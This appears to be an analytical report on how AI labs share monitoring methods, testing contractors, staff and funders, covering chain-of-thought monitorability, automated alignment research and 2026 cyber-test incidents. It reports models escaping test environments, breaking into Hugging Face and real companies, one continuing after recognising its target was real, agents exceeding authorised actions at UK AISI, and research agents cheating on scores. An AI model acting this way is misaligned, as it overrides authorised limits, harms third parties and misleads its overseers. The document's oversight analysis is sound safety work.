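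In July 2025, researchers from competing labs jointly made the case for chain-of-thought monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Of the paper's 41 authors, 24 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon, and none at xAI. Six worked at UK AISI, and others at METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. So the people best placed to judge the labs' use of the method from outside had helped make the case for it.

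To their credit, they did not present chain-of-thought monitoring as a permanent solution. It could fail if labs changed what they reward in training, or built models that reason without words. The premise is unusually easy to test because researchers can track how much information a monitor gets from the reasoning as models change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes scoring whether a reader can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A language model does the scoring, which is cheap, but it may rate text as clear that a person would find unclear.

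OpenAI and Anthropic made the same training mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that AI graders at OpenAI had seen the chains of thought of models in training, which the company had meant to prevent. Anthropic had accidentally done the same with several models, including Mythos. OpenAI found no clear damage, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The two companies presumably did not copy the error from each other, but seem to have found the same part of the job difficult, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

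In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less informative to monitors than the previous model's. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. He also wrote that models can do more without writing any reasoning, which directly weakens the premise. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper.

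OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. If the system that raised the warnings reads the chain of thought, Astra's less informative reasoning could have lowered the count even if its behaviour had not improved. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

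Only a month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was expanding its chain-of-thought monitoring. That was still sensible, since a monitor that catches fewer problems is better than none. But other labs and outside evaluators also read chains of thought, and a change in how companies build models could weaken all their monitoring within a year or two.

Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

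### AI systems that do alignment research

The labs hope AI can help find replacements for methods that stop working. Pachocki wants OpenAI's automated researcher to work on alignment, and Anthropic published the results of a large experiment in August 2026.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small, freely available models. The problems included deception, invented facts, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five AI agents shared a survey of the literature and a forum for their results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

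The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models mostly kept ordinary abilities such as arithmetic, because the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged them.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, after spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. The results do show that AI can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to each person.

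The agents proposed similar methods. 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking taught the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature, which all the agents had read. If that literature misses something, hundreds of experiments could miss it too.

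Agents that explored more widely scored no higher, so uniformity did no obvious harm to the scores. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that accepted only novel methods. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Variety is therefore not guaranteed to help when a good test already exists. It is probably more valuable against problems that nobody has written a test for, but this experiment could not measure that.

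The checking was even less varied, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run, and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. But both the agent and its checker could miss cheating that the model does not recognise as wrong, so 2.4% is better read as a minimum.

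Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the labs' real plan, in which a model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models. However, the score came from the same audit on which Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours trying to improve the model's results. Sonnet 5 is also just slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, at 156 against 158 on Epoch's index, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could supervise a far more capable one.

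Three months before that experiment, four researchers at UK AISI argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that AI systems doing harder alignment research could unintentionally persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones those judges miss. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but later experiments can correct them, as happened when physicists dropped their belief in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light. A lab that wrongly declares a powerful model safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

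Bowkis and colleagues worry most about how evidence is combined. They imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a new model is not scheming, that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper's results are certain to suggest it is safe if it is, and have a 50% chance of doing so if it isn't. If the papers were independent, ten such results would cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten results would suggest the model is safe even if it were scheming. The chance of scheming would then be about 17%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would leave that figure almost unchanged.

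Anthropic's experiment does not refute this argument, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They chose problems that already had benchmarks, where a score shows whether a fix worked, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose having AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people can examine properly. They also suggest testing whether AI can combine correlated evidence correctly in cases where the answer is known.

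### The mistakes that language models share

A lab could use another company's model to check its own. How much that would help depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

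| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a lab, which will usually want a strong model as its checker. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

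In another test, one model marked other models' answers. It overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and it was especially generous to some models from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A plan in which each model supervises a better successor could run into both problems.

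Some of this agreement has causes other than similarity between the models. A question may have one tempting wrong answer that people would also choose, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. At least 36 models chose the same answer on seven of these, and the study traced agreement of this kind to flaws in the test. Models do seem more alike than people, however. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than human responses did.

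Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. A user who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

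These are mostly exam questions, and models may share more or fewer mistakes when they judge whether an experiment proves that an AI is safe. Labs could find out by planting known errors in research papers and recording which models miss them.

### Researchers who doubt the methods

Interpretability has divided the field most openly. Much of the recent interest is in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps by which a network turns its input into an answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" in remarks quoted by the publication Transformer, and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Some academics complain that newcomers rediscover methods that language researchers already had.

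Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in late 2025, according to Transformer, while Anthropic later made interpretability a larger part of its assessments. Like the split between OpenAI and Google DeepMind over persuasion, this difference suggests that the companies judged for themselves.

Others think no combination of these methods will be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can make a superhuman AI safe with anything like present techniques, and that governments should stop its development. They think developers grow such systems without understanding them and will get no second chance if the first one escapes control.

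Pachocki accepts much of this. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But he thinks labs can improve their methods step by step, with help from AI, if they slow down when necessary. The dispute is mainly about whether an early failure would leave time to correct the method. Success with today's models cannot settle this, because both sides expect some success while the models are weak enough to control.

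The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition would cause people to lose control even if AI were well aligned. Companies would hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was profitable, and those that kept people involved would lose business. If he is right, people could lose control even if all five methods worked as intended, because none of them limits how much authority a company gives its AI.

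### What outsiders gain from common methods

The labs' similarity has good arguments in its favor. As the earlier calculations showed, building similar systems can lower the total risk when a single disaster would be impossible to recover from. It also lets people outside the labs do useful work, because what they learn from one model has a fair chance of applying to the next.

Anthropic's experiment supports this. The small models its agents repaired came from five developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, and each training run needed a single processor. A university could afford that, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. A fix that a student finds on a small model might help a company fix a large one, although the company would have to retest it.

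Shared tools also make results comparable, as shared categories of danger do. Anthropic's Petri, which tests a model by simulating conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, is free for anyone to use. Its second version added 70 scenarios and results for leading models from several developers. But developers can train their models to pass a shared audit, so at least one other audit should stay secret.

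Outsiders can also spot mistakes that companies have in common. After examining OpenAI's accidental grading of the chain of thought, Redwood Research's reviewer invited staff at other AI companies to send similar documents. A reviewer who sees several such reports can warn the next lab before it repeats the error, but only if companies admit their mistakes.

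## One testing contractor for four labs in 2026

The leading labs also hire some of the same outside firms. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, to measure how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. The labs believed the test machines were offline, but some could reach the internet, and models from all four labs entered the systems of real organisations.

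The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a simulated company's network. The labs had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. That left a closed network as the main thing stopping a model from attacking real computers. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

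### How the fault came to light

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incidents known at the time happened in April. Google's happened in May. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its records for similar incidents on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, caused by six of 141,006 test runs. Four of the six runs were against the same organisation.

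Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026). The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July.

| Lab | When the incidents happened | When the lab knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April or later; another in January | 24 July; August for the January case | 30 July; September for the January case |
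| OpenAI | Not given | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not given | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its automated search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the same outside partner built all four test environments. If so, faults of this kind went unnoticed for about six months.

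### Why four silences proved so little

Before July, as far as their accounts show, none of the four competing labs that used Irregular had checked whether the machines were offline. None had reported a problem either, which an outsider might have found reassuring. But a lab that never checks will report nothing whether the connection is open or closed, so by Goldman's test its silence adds no evidence.

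Suppose there was a 10% chance that the connection was open, and each lab independently had a 50% chance of noticing if it was. If all four labs then reported nothing, the chance would have fallen to less than 1%. But if no lab checked, the chance would have stayed at 10%, no matter how many labs reported nothing.

The models had the same false information. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, so when it reached real systems it mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Early in one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Analysts before the Iraq war similarly explained away a wall that contradicted Curveball's story. Without the false statement in its instructions, the model would have had less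 reason to dismiss what it found.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July. Even a reviewer who opened one of those transcripts would have seen a model attacking a company, which was the assigned task.

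All the evidence for the first three incidents was in Anthropic's records. Finding it took about a day once an incident unrelated to Irregular gave somebody a reason to look.

### Two incidents with other causes

Some reports wrongly blamed Irregular for the Hugging Face breach too. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) listed it among incidents that it traced to Irregular's misconfiguration. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article, put Irregular at the centre of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the breach began in the company's internal tests, where the models got around controls meant to keep them offline.

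UK AISI had a separate incident in a test that began on 25 July. It had given AI agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It specified which systems they could attack but not how they could use the wider internet. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

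These incidents need different remedies. Checking that the machines were offline would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. It would not have stopped the models that broke through OpenAI's controls, and at AISI the connection was supposed to be open.

The distinction also changes how much the incidents reveal about AI. There were three separate causes, though a reader of the headlines might count six failures of control, at four labs, Hugging Face and AISI. In three test environments run by different organisations, models still went beyond what their testers had authorised. That is better evidence of a problem with the models than four announcements about one contractor would be.

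Models also reacted differently to the same fault. Google told reporters that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini with Claude but leaves out the Claude model that stopped. The comparison is also weak because each company described its own model and nobody designed the runs as an experiment.

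### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to one underlying problem, which the company says it fixed before Anthropic's first announcement. In the scenario it describes, staff invented a company name without realising that it matched a real website's address. The test machines could reach the internet, so models from several client labs mistook the real site for their target.

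Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a model. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software helps little because it also flags the simulated attacks. According to the company, some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

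These conditions made the incidents hard to spot in the logs, but they don't explain why nobody confirmed beforehand that the machines were offline. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred, and argued that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular also traced the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic said each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario.

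An estimate of how often contractors misconfigure their tests should count one fault, if Irregular is right about the cause, but an estimate of the damage should count every organisation that a model entered. Irregular's account supports only the first estimate. The Record pointed out that AISI had published the number of unauthorised actions and when it detected them, named the models and promised an independent review.

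### When the labs told the public

Anthropic announced its first three incidents six days after finding them and urged other labs to search their own records. OpenAI published its account six days after hearing from Irregular. Meta confirmed its incident on the day The Information reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta promised to publish a full retrospective once it had the facts (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

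Google did not disclose its incidents publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. Google said it had made sure the three affected companies knew, and that no public announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. That position is reasonable if disclosure is only meant to help victims protect themselves, but outsiders also use disclosures to judge how widely a fault has spread. For more than six weeks, they knew of only three affected labs.

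Irregular knew about all four. In August it refused to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later wrote that it had waited to publish its findings until "all relevant customers" had commented, although Google had not yet done so. Irregular knew the most about the fault but was under pressure to say little about it, because clients that trust a contractor with unreleased models could leave if it isn't discreet.

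Separate announcements also made one fault look like several. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that the incidents were mainly a problem with one supplier, although the press had covered them for months as separate breakouts. A joint statement in early August would have made this clear immediately.

Using a contractor does not relieve a lab of responsibility. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning the company's own containment, monitoring and rules for testing models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

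### Why so few firms do this work

Irregular was about three years old at the time. According to The Next Web, it had raised $80 million and had a valuation of $450 million in 2025. Irregular says several leading labs use its testing platform, and its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* says it also designs tests for governments. An institute that bought such a test could share a blind spot with the labs, even if its own staff ran it.

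The market probably has room for only a few such firms. A realistic test needs a simulated company, built by people who understand both cyberattacks and AI models, and only a handful of labs have models advanced enough to need it. Once a contractor has built the test, running it for another lab costs much less than a newcomer would spend building one. Labs also have to trust the contractor with unreleased models whose safeguards are off, and they want results within days. Both are reasons to rehire a firm they have used before. Other companies do related work, such as Gray Swan in Pittsburgh, which tries to make leading models misbehave before their release.

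The Next Web argues that concentration is a greater risk than the misconfiguration itself. Concentration helped one mistake reach four labs, but four contractors would have had four chances to make a similar mistake. If all contractors are equally careful, the average number of affected labs is the same either way, as in the earlier four-lab example.

Sharing a contractor also sped up the repair. Anthropic searched only its own records, yet OpenAI learned of its own incident within two days of Anthropic's notice to Irregular. Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it was testing, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. If each lab had used a different contractor, the other three might have assumed that Anthropic's problem did not concern them. But a complete ban on internet access makes tests less realistic for all of Irregular's clients.

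The better argument for using several contractors is that a second firm's own test could reveal that the first firm's test underestimates how dangerous a lab's models are. A lab can check for itself whether a machine is offline, but this kind of error is much harder for it to discover.

### What changed afterwards

The incidents changed how labs run cyber tests, and some labs later announced wider pauses in training. Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers should keep the machines offline by default and check that they are offline before every test. They should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and monitor it throughout the real test.

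Two other rules address causes of these incidents. Testers should confirm that the exercise can be solved, because models often try another route when they cannot reach the intended target. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no connection. The instruction still applies if the tester is wrong and the machine is online.

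OpenAI promised to review its outside testing and to bring together institutes, evaluators and other labs to improve shared practices. Irregular planned a white paper on running cyber tests safely. Common rules would let testers learn from each other's accidents, but testers who followed them without further checks would all miss whatever the rules left out.

Some of the checking was more independent. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and reported no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, offering it all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident also requires staff interviews and could take weeks or months. To establish how many organisations the fault at Irregular affected, a reviewer would need the other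 three labs' transcripts, which Anthropic cannot provide.

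## Funders and staff shared by evaluators, institutes and labs

People who review AI companies from outside need funding. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, and approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

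### How concentrated the money is

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

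Its share of the total depends on what the total includes. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimates the AI safety spending of eleven grantmakers. The shares below come from adding up the bulletin's figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
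| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | 5% | $63M | 4% |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Two of the smallest funders have only one figure, which the table uses for both years. If the table used Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 instead of the digest's, Coefficient Giving's share would be 70%. The total leaves out governments, universities and the labs' own safety research, so Coefficient Giving funds a smaller share of all AI safety work than the table shows.

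Economists who study competition often summarise such a table by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. It was 1.8 in 2025 and should be about 2.7 in 2026.

There may be fewer independent judgements about what to fund in AI safety than there are donors. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advises more than 20 other donors to AI safety, and Longview mostly recommends grants that wealthy people then fund. Donors who follow either organisation's advice add money but not a separate judgement about where it should go.

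Government programmes are much smaller. UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 research projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much in August 2026. The project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and two of the funders in the digest, so it isn't a wholly separate source of funding either. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the total. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

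All these sums are tiny compared with what the labs spend on AI itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi estimates that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing over the coming years.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its own giving and Good Ventures' made up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct "our blind spots". It also admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was raising the value of technical safety research. A smaller fund had already been paying for some of that research.

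Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient Giving thinks are excellent, possibly including work by some conservative AI policy groups. Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' least valuable grants in the field. If the estimate is right, Good Ventures' limits left some of the better projects short of money. But the estimate comes from an appeal for donations, which is a reason to trust it less.

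### How money can narrow research without any instruction

Researchers who depend on one funder have reason to guess what it wants. One adviser to philanthropists recalls strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If a charity then drops the idea, the funder never receives the application, so it can't know what it missed, and even a complete list of its grants would not show it.

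Calls for proposals are a clearer signal of what a funder wants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to found ambitious safety organisations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, and it includes a list of specific ideas. Such a list can get someone working on a neglected problem, but researchers with other ideas can also see that the listed ones are easier to fund.

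Quick grant decisions may favour people whom grantmakers already know, because unknown applicants take longer to assess. Coefficient Giving now usually needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal in mathematics, a credential that grantmakers can check quickly. This decision probably added variety, though, because the institute aims to bring mathematicians into a field dominated by computer scientists.

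The cost of a method matters too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why so little research on AI safety and ethics studies people directly, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline valued such work more than they practised it.

Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. After losing a grant, one interviewee could not run a $300,000 study, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder that counts papers could get 300 computational papers for the cost of that one study.

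This is only weak evidence that funders' preferences shape the field. Worries about careers averaged just 0.9. Some of the resistance came from researchers, since technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than social scientists did, and several interviewees' supervisors discouraged such work. One interviewee complained that at a recent conference "the safety groups have money and presence", but another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to social research. Most respondents worked at universities, so the results may not apply to the non-profits that Coefficient Giving supports.

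If studies of people stay rare, researchers will know least about the dangers that only such studies can measure. One of these is long-term dependence on chatbots, which the labs' safety policies mostly leave out.

### How a field comes to hire people who agree

Suppose qualified people are evenly divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A training programme, a funder and an employer select from them in turn, each three times as likely to pick a believer as a doubter. Believers outnumber doubters by three to one after the first selection, nine to one after the second and 27 to one after the third. By then 96% of the staff believe AI could cause a catastrophe, although nobody has changed their mind. This can happen without prejudice, because people who take a danger seriously are also more likely to apply.

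Coefficient Giving has paid for the training of many people in the field. It supports MATS, which matches new researchers with mentors. Coefficient Giving cites MATS's own figure that four in five graduates later take jobs in the field, some with AI companies or the US government. It also supports BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people, including staff at UK AISI and the leading labs. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so those who select applicants have a growing influence on who enters the field.

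Hiring like-minded people is often efficient. An independent researcher vetting applicants for his own team told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. One member of the effective altruism movement argued, in an essay about the movement based on experience from 2015 to 2020, that colleagues who share values spend little time arguing about fundamentals but are also less likely to notice when a fundamental belief is wrong.

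The essay supported this with surveys of people's moral views. In 2019, 81% of the effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong. Only 23% of professional philosophers did. Effective altruists may have found the right answer, or the movement may attract people who were already consequentialists. The essay relied mostly on personal experience, and the survey covered the whole movement, so neither shows how uniform AI safety staff are.

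Staff also move between the organisations. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading labs, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. The table lists some moves by people in public roles.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Head of safety at CAISI |
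| Jacob Hilton | Researcher at OpenAI | Runs the Alignment Research Center |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Works at Anthropic |
| Joe Carlsmith | Led a research team at Open Philanthropy | Helps design Claude's character and Constitution at Anthropic |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founded OpenAI | Runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team |

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes his move from a funder to a lab. His team at Open Philanthropy investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, and someone had summed up these beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He then went to work on the document that Anthropic uses to train and judge its models. He did not necessarily take the funder's opinions with him, but an outsider who finds the two organisations in agreement should not assume that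 they reached their views independently.

Such moves can help evaluators, because a former lab employee knows which records to ask for and when an answer sounds evasive. Some people also leave an organisation because they disagree with it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI together in 2020 and have since sometimes taken a different course from other labs. A list of former employers can show that people had the chance to absorb the same ideas, but their publications are better evidence of whether they did.

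### What Anthropic's wealth could change

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders then held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that employees' equity came to about $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or more than $112 billion at that share price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the same pledges at $37.8 billion.

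Anthropic and its employees have promised more. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate that combines a company fund worth about $80 billion, about $23 billion in employee pledges and about $53 billion in matching gifts from Anthropic. The total does not seem to include the founders' pledges.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The company fund's first commitment, for example, was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The amounts depend on the share price and on whether people keep their pledges. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism. Even 1% of the founders' pledges would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

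An organisation that assesses Anthropic could therefore come to depend on gifts from Anthropic's staff. Even without any threat, an evaluator that hopes for a large donation in 2028 has a reason to soften a report in 2026, and may do so without noticing. In theory it also has an interest in Anthropic's share price, since a 10% fall would cut the founders' pledges by more than $11 billion. That incentive is weak, because no single evaluator could expect more than a very small share of the money, and it matters less than staying on good terms with the donors.

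Evaluators could refuse money from AI companies, but a rule covering only companies would still allow gifts of shares from employees and grants from funds that employees financed. A useful rule would have to cover those too, and evaluators would need other donors to replace the lost money.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that organisations and researchers already avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing future grants or jobs. It also calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder. That is hard to reconcile with the funder digest, since most of the largest funder's money comes from Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook.

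Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. It was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that they wanted to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The claim about fear is harder to test, because a researcher who stays silent may simply think well of Anthropic. The day before the share sale, the centre also led a public statement condemning the company, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. Fear hasn't silenced everyone, though a laureate has much less to lose than a junior researcher looking for a first job.

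### Funders that could lose their money together

The number of large funders is growing, but more of their money comes from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and the new donors from Anthropic own Anthropic shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily exposed to AI. If the leading labs lost 80% of their value, many of the field's funders might have to cut grants at the same time. One commenter on Chen's questions put the chance of such a crash within two years at more than 10%.

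Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, but OpenAI has since delayed its plans. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies.

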